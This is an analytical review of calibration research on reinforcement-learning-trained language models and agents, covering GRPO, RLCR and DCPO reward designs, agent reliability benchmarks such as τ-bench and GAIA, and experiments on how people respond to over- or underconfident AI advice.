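In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, an automatic checker gives each attempt at a problem a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of attempts at one problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

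When an agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its stated confidence has no effect on the reward. An agent that is right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.6 per problem whether it reports 60% or 100% confidence, so the training does not correct its overconfidence when it reports 100%.

Researchers also compute a second kind of confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own tokens (words or parts of words). Training tends to raise this confidence directly, because it makes rewarded text more probable. A policy that divides its probability among several right responses earns as much reward as one that always gives the same right response, but the reward does nothing to preserve this variety. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they argue that, without a term that encourages variety,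 every optimal policy gives a single right response a probability of 1. When they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, its token-based confidence on the 30 contest problems of AIME24 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, the averages were:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based confidence, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
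| Token-based confidence, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The overconfidence column reports a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By Ma and colleagues' definition, it can't be larger than the ECE, but the reported values often are, so Ma and colleagues probably averaged over the overconfident bins alone. Overconfidence rose for token-based confidence and fell for stated confidence. The ECE fell for both because accuracy increased more than confidence did. Whether GRPO made this model more overconfident therefore depends on which confidence measure an operator would see.

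Discrimination got worse on both measures. After training, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.532, close to chance, so it would have been little help to an operator choosing which answers to check.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a direct remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method, RLCR, includes a Brier penalty in the reward. With $Y$ for a right (1) or wrong (0) answer and $c$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

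$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2$$

The table below shows the average rewards for an agent that is right 60% of the time. For comparison, the last column uses $|c - Y|$ as the penalty.

| Stated confidence | No penalty | Brier penalty | Absolute-error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the Brier penalty, the agent maximizes its average reward by reporting its actual success rate, $p$, which makes the penalty a *proper* scoring rule. The average reward is then $p^2$, so it still increases with accuracy. The absolute-error penalty looks similar but is not proper, and here the agent would maximize its average reward by falsely reporting 100%.

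Ma and colleagues trained the same model with RLCR. Its average ECE was 0.139, compared with 0.372 for stated confidence after GRPO, and its AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.532. They conclude that such combined rewards improve calibration but reduce accuracy, and cite AIME24, where accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with GRPO. The average difference was much smaller, 56.5% against 57.4%, and RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five benchmarks. RLCR's average accuracy was 3.9 points lower than GRPO's when the GRPO model was not asked to state its confidence. RLCR was also less accurate than GRPO on all three coding benchmarks, with the largest gap on LiveCodeBench v5, where RLCR solved 26.7% of problems and GRPO solved 32.0%.

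Their explanation for the loss is a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model's parameters. Let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence attached to a response $y$, and let the model's confidence on a problem be the average of $\phi$ over its possible responses. Right responses usually come with higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more probable raises the average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires a lower average. For an accuracy goal $J_{\text{acc}}$ and a calibration loss $\ell$ with goal $J_{\text{cal}} = -\ell$, they derive

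$$\big\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \big\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(R(y), \phi(y)\big) < 0$$

where $R(y)$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. (The inner product is the Fisher one, which measures changes in parameters by their effect on the policy.) A negative value means that a step towards one goal is, to some extent, a step away from the other.

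Suppose a model gives a correct response with 95% confidence half the time and a wrong response with 85% confidence the other half. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 90%. If training can change only how often the model gives each response, it can lower average confidence only by making the wrong response more common.

However, the derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target. If the share of right responses rises to 60%, average confidence rises to 91%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 31. Improving accuracy can therefore improve calibration even in an overconfident model, as the falling ECE under plain GRPO suggests. The conflict arises when a method pulls confidence towards a target without giving credit for gains in accuracy.

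### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), applies different rewards to different parts of the output. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, and a second reward adjusts only those of the confidence tokens. The separation is incomplete because both rewards change the same network.

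The confidence target combines whether this attempt was right with the share of the group's attempts that were right. If five of eight attempts are right and the two parts count equally, the target is 0.81 for a right attempt and 0.31 for a wrong one. The group's share is a steadier signal than a single result, while including the attempt's own result trains the model to tell its right attempts from its wrong ones.

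| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last row is better evidence for separating the rewards than the gradient argument, because only the separation differs. DCPO's gains over RLCR are mainly in accuracy and discrimination. On AIME24, its AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.823 for RLCR. On the three coding benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and lowered the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. Ma and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict the unmodified GRPO model's errors from token statistics, but the classifier's AUROC averaged only 0.575 on the mathematics benchmarks.

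The theorem that supports DCPO assumes a proper scoring rule, but DCPO's confidence reward is based on the absolute distance from the target, which is not one. In the example with five right attempts out of eight, a model that can't tell which attempts are right would maximise its expected reward by always reporting 0.81, although it is right only 62.5% of the time. The measured ECE suggests that this bias was modest on these benchmarks. It could matter more on unfamiliar problems, where the model is less able to recognise its own mistakes.

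### Training more on wrong predictions

Instead of rewarding a confidence figure, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, ask the agent to predict each outcome and train harder on the attempts it got wrong about itself. After an attempt, but before the checker's verdict, the same model answers a separate question about whether the attempt will succeed. It can answer yes, no or uncertain. The first two answers give four cells:

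| | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent predicts success** | Confident success | Overconfident failure |
| **Agent predicts failure** | Underconfident success | Aware failure |

The method multiplies the training update by $1+\alpha$ for overconfident failures and underconfident successes, which doubles the update at the default $\alpha = 1$. The agent receives no reward for a correct prediction, so its predictions can improve only indirectly, through the parameters they share with the policy or because the agent gets better at the task.

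On science questions, about 75% of the successes predicted by OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, were failures before training. Ordinary training reduced this to 34%, the default weighting to 24%, and $\alpha = 0.5$ to 21%. In two controls, doubling the weight of randomly chosen attempts gave 33%, and doubling the weight of every failed attempt gave 25%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from putting more weight on failures, which doesn't require the agent's predictions. Average accuracy rose from 63.0% to at most 65.8%, compared with 65.4% under random reweighting. On a tool-use benchmark, 41% of predicted successes failed after ordinary training, 36% after random reweighting and 34% with the new method.

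The measure also improves whenever accuracy does, even if the agent's predictions are no more informative. If an agent always predicts success, 40% of its predictions are wrong when it succeeds 60% of the time, and 20% are wrong when it succeeds 80% of the time.

In longer conversations with a simulated user, where another language model judged each turn, overconfident failures made up only 4–5% of turns, but underconfident successes made up 14–35%, depending on the training method. An operator who rejected every turn that the agent expected to fail would discard all of those successes. The default weighting reduced wrong predictions from 16.5% to 12.2% of turns under GRPO and from 37.2% to 18.1% under distillation, in which the model learns from a version of itself that sees the feedback.

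With $\alpha = 2$ under GRPO, only 2.5% of predicted successes failed, the lowest rate among the GRPO settings. But Zhang and colleagues found that the agent had come to predict failure almost every time. It mispredicted 16.0% of turns, nearly as many as without the method. A developer who tracked only overconfident failures would have chosen this setting as the safest, although its predictions no longer helped much to tell good turns from bad ones.

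### From one answer to a whole task

A confidence figure for one answer or one turn doesn't give the chance that a long task will succeed. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that depend on the same fair coin flip. A confidence of 50% is calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that the task succeeds. But if both steps need heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds.

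The range is wide for longer tasks too. If a task requires ten steps to succeed and each does so 95% of the time, the whole task could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 60%. An agent that can retry a failed step may do better than 95%, because it can still complete the task after a step fails.

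Lin and colleagues sort the uncertainty in such tasks into five sources. Two are the familiar aleatoric and epistemic kinds, and the others come from acting over many steps with tools and other agents:

| Source | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | An instruction has several valid readings | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | The model's knowledge is missing or out of date | Look it up or hand over |
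| Tools and environment | Search results contradict each other | Check another source or repeat the query |
| Accumulated | An early misreading affects every later step | Replan or go back |
| Other agents | Several agents agree because they share an error | Keep dissenting views and arbitrate |

Lin and colleagues propose Trajectory-Checkpoint ECE, an evaluation protocol that compares the agent's confidence at several points in a task with the final outcome and reports the error at each point separately. Suppose 100 runs reach step 10, all with 60% confidence, and 70 of them succeed. Fifty of the runs reach step 40, again with 60% confidence, and 20 of those succeed. If the estimates are pooled, 90 of the 150 belong to successful runs, which is 60%, so the ECE is zero. Yet the agent is underconfident by 10 percentage points at step 10 and overconfident by 20 at step 40.

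In three experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. An operator of those agents might therefore have learned as much about the chance of success from the number of steps taken as from the stated confidence.

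The operator also needs to know whether stepping in would help. Two runs can each have a 40% risk of failure, one because of a mistake she could still undo and the other because it is waiting on an unreliable tool. Lin and colleagues use the term *intervention advantage* for the expected benefit of acting now rather than letting the agent continue, and note that researchers have no standard way to estimate it.

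### How well agents predict their own failures

The broadest comparison of commercial models comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who tested 15 of them. They define twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order and cost the same |
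| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | ECE, AUROC and Brier score, each expressed so that higher is better |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

Outcome consistency is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. Four successes in five give 0.36. Low consistency limits how well any confidence figure can separate successes from failures. If a task succeeds in three of five identical runs for reasons the agent can't observe, the best the agent can do is report 60% every time.

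To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finishes the task. The agent still has the full record of its work, and the prompt reminds it to consider errors, ambiguities and the reliability of its sources. Users of commercial models can do the same, because the method needs no access to the model's internals. But in τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline customers, an agent may already have issued the wrong refund by the time it gives its rating. A good score on this test therefore doesn't establish that the agent could have warned anyone beforehand.

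Claude models were the best calibrated on both benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web browsing and files, Claude Opus 4.5 was especially well calibrated, and its successor, Opus 4.7, was the only consistently underconfident model. The models were weaker at discrimination, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could noticeably raise their accuracy on GAIA by withholding their least confident answers. On τ-bench, most models gained no more from this than from withholding answers at random, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained slightly more.

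Newer models have improved the picture on τ-bench. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives the results for a model from March 2024 that reported high confidence and mostly failed. For GPT-5.2, from December 2025, Princeton lists much smaller errors, and Princeton lists smaller ones again for GPT-5.5, from April 2026:

| τ-bench | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
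|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.411 | 0.620 | 0.163 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.272 | 0.567 | 0.305 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.110 | 0.720 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The last column is the score each agent would get by reporting its average success rate every time. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 scored worse than that. GPT-5.5 scored slightly better, so its individual ratings added a little information. Rabanser and colleagues call every agent's overconfidence on τ-bench severe, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's ECE of 0.11.

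On GAIA, calibration has improved in recent models, while discrimination has stagnated and in some cases worsened. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall on GAIA than their predecessors. Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents' AUROCs range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, is one of the two at the bottom of that range. The newest model in the comparison dates from May 2026.

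The companies that train these agents don't publish enough about the training for outsiders to tell whether a change in rewards improved calibration. On GAIA, models that reason at length before answering were not significantly more predictable than other models.

Errors in the benchmarks can distort these results in either direction. Earlier work had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong, and calibration improved for most agents after the researchers removed the faulty tasks. On GAIA, agents had been able to find the answers in a stored file or in copies of the benchmark online. An agent that has found the answers has good reason to be confident, but its confidence doesn't show how well it would do on a new problem. The researchers blocked access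 to both sources before their final tests.

### Why rare operational states are missing

Benchmarks this small contain few rare situations. A type of situation that arises in 1% of tasks has a 77% chance of being absent from a set of 26 tasks and a 19% chance of being absent from a set of 165. Running each task five times repeats the same situations without adding new ones.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately give each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a truncated reply. Most of these faults are easy to notice, and the agent can often recover by trying again. In a control room, a sensor that keeps sending a plausible but outdated reading is more dangerous. The robustness metrics compare only accuracy with and without faults, so they don't measure whether an agent's confidence falls when its information gets worse.

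Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect misplaced confidence in such states. Training can make a model nearly certain of its response to a familiar problem, and that certainty carries over to problems that look almost the same, even if a small difference changes the right answer. For example, an agent may have learned to reroute current whenever a line approaches its limit. If maintenance lowers the limit of the line that would take the extra current, only one number in the agent's input changes, so it may recommend the same action with the same confidence. Their experiments used standard mathematics and coding problems, so this example remains a prediction. Testing it would require giving an agent pairs of tasks that differ in one decisive detail and recording its confidence before it acts on either.

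## Experiments with people who receive miscalibrated advice

Benchmarks can measure whether an agent's confidence is accurate but not how people respond to it, so researchers give people advice whose stated confidence is too high or too low. The advisers are not reinforcement-learning agents but simulations with answers and confidence scores fixed in advance, ordinary classifiers, or language models that answer questions. Researchers can change an adviser's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy the same, which isolates the human response.

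Few experiments have given people miscalibrated advice. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Only three varied how confident the AI sounded, and all three used simulated systems. Twenty-four of the 33 measured trust only by asking people about it.

In an earlier study, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people a confidence score for each AI recommendation. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. According to the summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), this was because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

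Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, got a similar result with 94 people who guessed from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Their well-calibrated classifier was right on 60% of the cases where its confidence averaged 60%, and on 90% of those where it averaged 90%. Participants who saw its confidence scores relied less on both wrong and right advice, and their accuracy did not change significantly. If a person is also right on only 60% of the low-confidence cases, they gain nothing by rejecting the classifier's advice on them.

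### Confidence ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to tell whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got 65.1% of such photos right. Each participant chose a city, saw an AI adviser's choice and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The adviser was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the last. Individual confidence scores varied by up to 15 points around the average. Participants did ten practice photos, answered a questionnaire and then did 30 more photos, without learning which answers were right.

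Very few noticed the miscalibration. The questionnaire asked whether the adviser was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident adviser and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, and random guessing would have given 33%. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but behaviour did:

| Adviser's average confidence | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
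|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

Overconfidence in the adviser cut the gain from advice by 39%, and underconfidence cut it by 45%. If each group began near 65%, people with the calibrated adviser ended at about 77%, better than they or the adviser would have done alone. The other two groups ended at about 72%, slightly above the adviser's own 70%.

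The disuse rates seem to overstate how often participants rejected correct advice. Li and colleagues count every photo on which the adviser was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. This seems to include photos that the participant had already got right, because the reported gains would not make sense otherwise. The adviser was right on 21 of the 30 photos, so a disuse rate of 73% means about 5.7 switches to a right answer. A misuse rate of 28% on the other nine photos means about 2.5 switches to a wrong answer.

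Li and colleagues also report that misuse, disuse and the overall rate of switching fully explain the loss of accuracy. This is nearly true by definition, because the advice could affect a participant's accuracy only by making them switch.

### Warning people about the miscalibration

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues added help during the practice photos. Participants read a statement saying whether their adviser was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, learned after each photo whether their final answer was right, and at the end saw how accurate they and the adviser had been. The 30 main photos again came without feedback. Because participants received all the help together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the statement. The two experiments also recruited their participants separately, which limits comparisons between them.

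About three quarters of participants with a miscalibrated adviser now identified the problem (76% for underconfidence and 74% for overconfidence). The rest did not, although they had just read the answer. Converting the reported rates into counts per 30 photos shows how little the help achieved:

| | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
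| Calibrated, no help | 5.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Calibrated, with help | 5.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Overconfident, no help | 5.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Overconfident, with help | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Underconfident, no help | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Underconfident, with help | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

(The net gain is larger than the difference between the two kinds of switch because some switches to a wrong answer replaced another wrong answer.)

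With the overconfident adviser, the warning cut misuse from 41% to 32% but raised disuse from 73% to 80%, and the small improvement in the gain was not significant. With the underconfident adviser, the warning should have led people to follow the advice more, but disuse fell only from 83% to 80%, which was also not significant.

The help also lowered people's trust in the advisers' answers, although both advisers were as accurate as before. On a seven-point scale, trust fell from 5.2 to 4.4 for the overconfident adviser and from 5.0 to 4.4 for the underconfident one. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge advisers as they judge colleagues, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

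The wording of the warning may have contributed. It gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. A participant who took that example literally would have subtracted 20 points from the adviser's average confidence of 80%, instead of the correct 10, which would make the adviser seem less accurate than the participant. This explanation does not work for the underconfident adviser, because the example in that warning would have made the adviser look better than it was.

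An interface could avoid the problem by showing 70% whenever the adviser reports 80%. This is ordinary recalibration, and Li and colleagues also regard calibrating the adviser as the fundamental solution.

### Fifty trials with immediate feedback

People can correct for some kinds of miscalibration themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right, and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The simulated AI was right half the time.

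| Adviser | Typical confidence when right / wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% / 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% / 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% / 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% / 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident adviser accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the last ten trials. Participants had much more trouble with the reversed adviser because its confidence was high when it was wrong. In that group, 44% of participants got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

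Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model of how a participant reads a confidence score. Let $c_t$ be the stated confidence on trial $t$ and $v_t$ the probability that the participant gives the AI of being right:

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Here $b_t$ is baseline trust and $w_t$ is sensitivity to the score. A person with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes every score at face value, and a person with a negative $w$ treats high confidence as a bad sign. After each trial the participant learns whether the AI was right ($g_t=1$) or wrong ($g_t=0$) and adjusts both numbers:

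$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,(g_t - v_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,(g_t - v_t)\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ can differ between trials on which the AI was right and trials on which it was wrong.

Take a participant who starts at the estimated average, $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$, and sees the overconfident adviser report 60%. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405, so the right-hand side is $0.60 + 0.69 \times 0.405 = 0.88$, which corresponds to a probability of 71%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the error is $-0.71$. For wrong answers, the estimated learning rates in this group were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. The update is then

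$$b = 0.60 - 0.46 \times 0.71 = 0.27, \qquad w = 0.69 - 0.05 \times 0.71 \times 0.405 = 0.68$$

The next time the adviser reports 60%, the participant reads it as 63% instead of 71%. The failure also affects how the participant reads other scores, such as 90%, which they now read as 85% instead of 89%.

By trial 50, baseline trust in this group had fallen to about −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. With those values, a participant treats a confidence score of 60% as 32%, and 90% as 99%. In the reversed group, participants who learned ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15. Those who did not learn ended at 0.01, so they had apparently stopped using the scores without realizing that they should do the opposite of what the scores suggested.

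The model matched 75% of individual decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Steyvers don't compare it with a simpler rule, such as accepting everything above a cut-off and moving the cut-off after mistakes, so the fit doesn't establish that people track two separate quantities.

### Why people learned in one experiment and not in the other

Feedback is the obvious difference, but it can't be the whole explanation. Participants in Li and colleagues' first experiment received none, so they could judge the adviser only by whether it agreed with them. The second experiment provided feedback for ten photos, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed.

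Ten photos are too few to detect an error of ten points. An adviser that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time, so seven right answers out of ten are almost no evidence that 80% is too high. Estimating a 70% success rate to within ten points takes about 81 cases. Li and Steyvers' participants had also learned little early on, with an accuracy of 55% over the first ten trials with the overconfident adviser. Even 50 trials would have been too few for the adviser in the photo task.

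Fifty trials seem to have been enough because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so sharply. An ideal observer could have judged correctly whether Li and Steyvers' AI was right in 97% of cases, and the AI's scores had an AUROC above 0.99. The distributions they used imply that the overconfident adviser was right only about 1% of the time when it reported 60% confidence, and almost always right when it reported 90%. Participants only had to find a cut-off near 73%, and a few failures at 60% would have pointed them towards it.

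This adviser was overconfident only on average, reporting about 69% confidence while being right half the time. It almost never gave a wrong recommendation at 90% confidence, the case that should worry an operator most. Li and colleagues don't say whether their adviser's scores were higher when it was right. They call it calibrated if its average confidence equals its average accuracy, a criterion that doesn't cover individual scores. Real agents probably resemble the photo adviser more than the dots adviser, since the AUROCs that Rabanser and colleagues measured on benchmarks lay between 0.54 and 0.75.

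Poelitz and colleagues tested the effect of separation without giving any feedback. They showed 210 people recorded moves from a puzzle in which a language model, GPT-4.1, chose pieces from a human partner's descriptions. Participants took the partner's place and said whether they would accept each move. The model had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. One group could see the board, and the other four had to rely on the model's message, which Poelitz and colleagues varied:

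| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus doubt on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus doubt when the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |

For the third message, the researchers used the known answers to express doubt about roughly half of the wrong moves. People responded to the doubt immediately and did nearly as well as the group that saw the board, which accepted 30% of the wrong moves and 65% of the right ones.

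The last message expressed doubt about particular moves based on the model's own uncertainty. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely more than the 64% expected from flagging moves at random. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves shrank from 21.5 points with the description alone to 10 points, although this difference was not statistically significant. Participants accepted right moves 49% of the time when they were flagged, compared with 87% for the same moves without the flag.

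People can therefore use a confidence signal without feedback if it separates right from wrong advice well and means what they expect. They seem to need feedback when the scale is unfamiliar, and a lot of it when the miscalibration is small or the signal is weak. No single experiment has varied feedback, the number of trials and how well the signal separates right from wrong advice, so their relative importance remains uncertain. A photo task with several hundred trials and scores no more informative than those of current agents would be a good test.

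### What this implies for rare states

None of these experiments included rare states, so applying their results to such states requires inference. The most direct inference is that operators would get too little practice with them. At one decision every five minutes, a state that arises once in 100 decisions comes up 50 times in about 17 days. Those 50 cases would be spread across shifts, so each operator would see only some of them.

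Operators also get less information per example. Li and Steyvers' participants found out whether the AI was right even when they had judged that it was wrong. An operator doesn't find out whether the recommendations she rejects were right, so unjustified distrust of an agent could last indefinitely.

Experience in common states could even make things worse. Suppose an operator has learned to read 95% as 95% ($b=0$, $w=1$), because such recommendations succeed that often in common states. Then a recommendation fails in a rare state, where the agent also reports 95% but is right only 40% of the time. With the learning rates from the overconfident group, her reading of 95% drops to 89%, and two successes in common states bring it back to 95%. If only one state in a hundred is rare, her reading would never get near the correct 40%.

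The calculation uses learning rates from a nine-minute task, and the model cannot represent an adviser that is reliable in one kind of state and unreliable in another. Real operators might learn this distinction if they can recognise the rare state and remember what happened last time. But if the states unfamiliar to the agent look ordinary to the operator, she has no cue for when to apply what she learned.

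A general warning that the agent is overconfident would probably cause disuse in common states, as it seems to have done in Li and colleagues' second experiment. A warning shown only in rare states would be better if the system can detect those states. Poelitz and colleagues' results suggest that a poor detector would discourage people from following good recommendations while failing to flag many bad ones.

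### The user's own confidence

People deciding whether to follow advice also have to judge how likely their own alternative is to work. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles, rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and then look at an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if their own confidence was 1 and 35.9% if it was 5. This is sensible if the students' confidence was justified, but otherwise it leads to disuse of the AI's advice.

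Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, compared how people's own confidence and a model's confidence affect their reliance on the model. Their 112 participants predicted whether people earned more than $100,000, with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Participants reported relying on the model 7.8% less when they were confident themselves, and 2.4% more when the model was confident. Papantonis and Belle conclude that self-confidence matters most.

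The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2.4% is an average over four groups, one of which never saw the model's confidence. In the group whose only information about the model's reliability was a confidence score for each prediction, high model confidence raised reliance by 9.8%. Two other groups also saw how often the model was right for each kind of prediction, and one of these saw explanations too. In both groups, reliance hardly depended on the score. Other information on the screen may therefore matter as much as the operator's self-confidence.

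Papantonis and Belle's accuracy results are more useful for design. The model improved accuracy mainly when the participant was unsure and the model was confident. Accuracy barely changed when the participant was confident and the model was not. A confidence display is therefore most useful when the operator is unsure and the agent has good reason to be confident. In rare states, the operator may well be unsure, but the agent's high confidence is least reliable.

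People's self-confidence is often miscalibrated too. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with 94 people, those whose self-confidence was less well calibrated relied more on wrong advice (rank correlation 0.34) and less on right advice (0.40). These correlations may partly reflect ability, because Ma and colleagues count every wrong final answer as inappropriate reliance, including answers the participant would have got wrong alone.

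Ma and colleagues then tried to improve people's self-assessment, first without any AI. They compared three methods with a control group, using 241 participants in total:

- Explaining why one's answer might be wrong lowered the calibration error, but participants found it mentally demanding.
- Betting small sums on each answer did not lower it significantly.
- Feedback on whether one's confidence had matched the result, with a reliability diagram at the end, lowered it without making the task less pleasant.

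Participants in the control group considered their own confidence more appropriate than those in the first and last groups did, but the control group's confidence was less well calibrated.

Ma and colleagues tested whether such feedback improves the use of AI advice with another 117 people. People who had received it were better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. They rejected correct advice less often and made more accurate decisions, but they did not accept wrong advice less often. Part of the benefit may come from practice, since the feedback session gave them 20 extra cases with answers. All three methods had also raised people's accuracy when they worked without an AI.

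### Probabilities or explanations

Cohen and colleagues also compared ways of helping people decide when to follow an AI. They gave 100 students ten difficult visual puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Students without help got 24.6% right. Students who saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a probability for each option, got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. Those shown probabilities scored highest, but scores did not differ significantly among the four kinds of help.

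The results were very different when 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was again right on six out of ten:

| Help | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
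| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why the probabilities didn't help people. Its explanations did help, perhaps because readers can check a verbal argument more easily than a percentage, but people still failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes. In the study with 27 students, explanations raised the students' confidence in their answers but not their accuracy. The two tasks differed in subject, AI model and quality of explanations, so the results don't establish that probabilities suit visual problems and explanations suit verbal ones.

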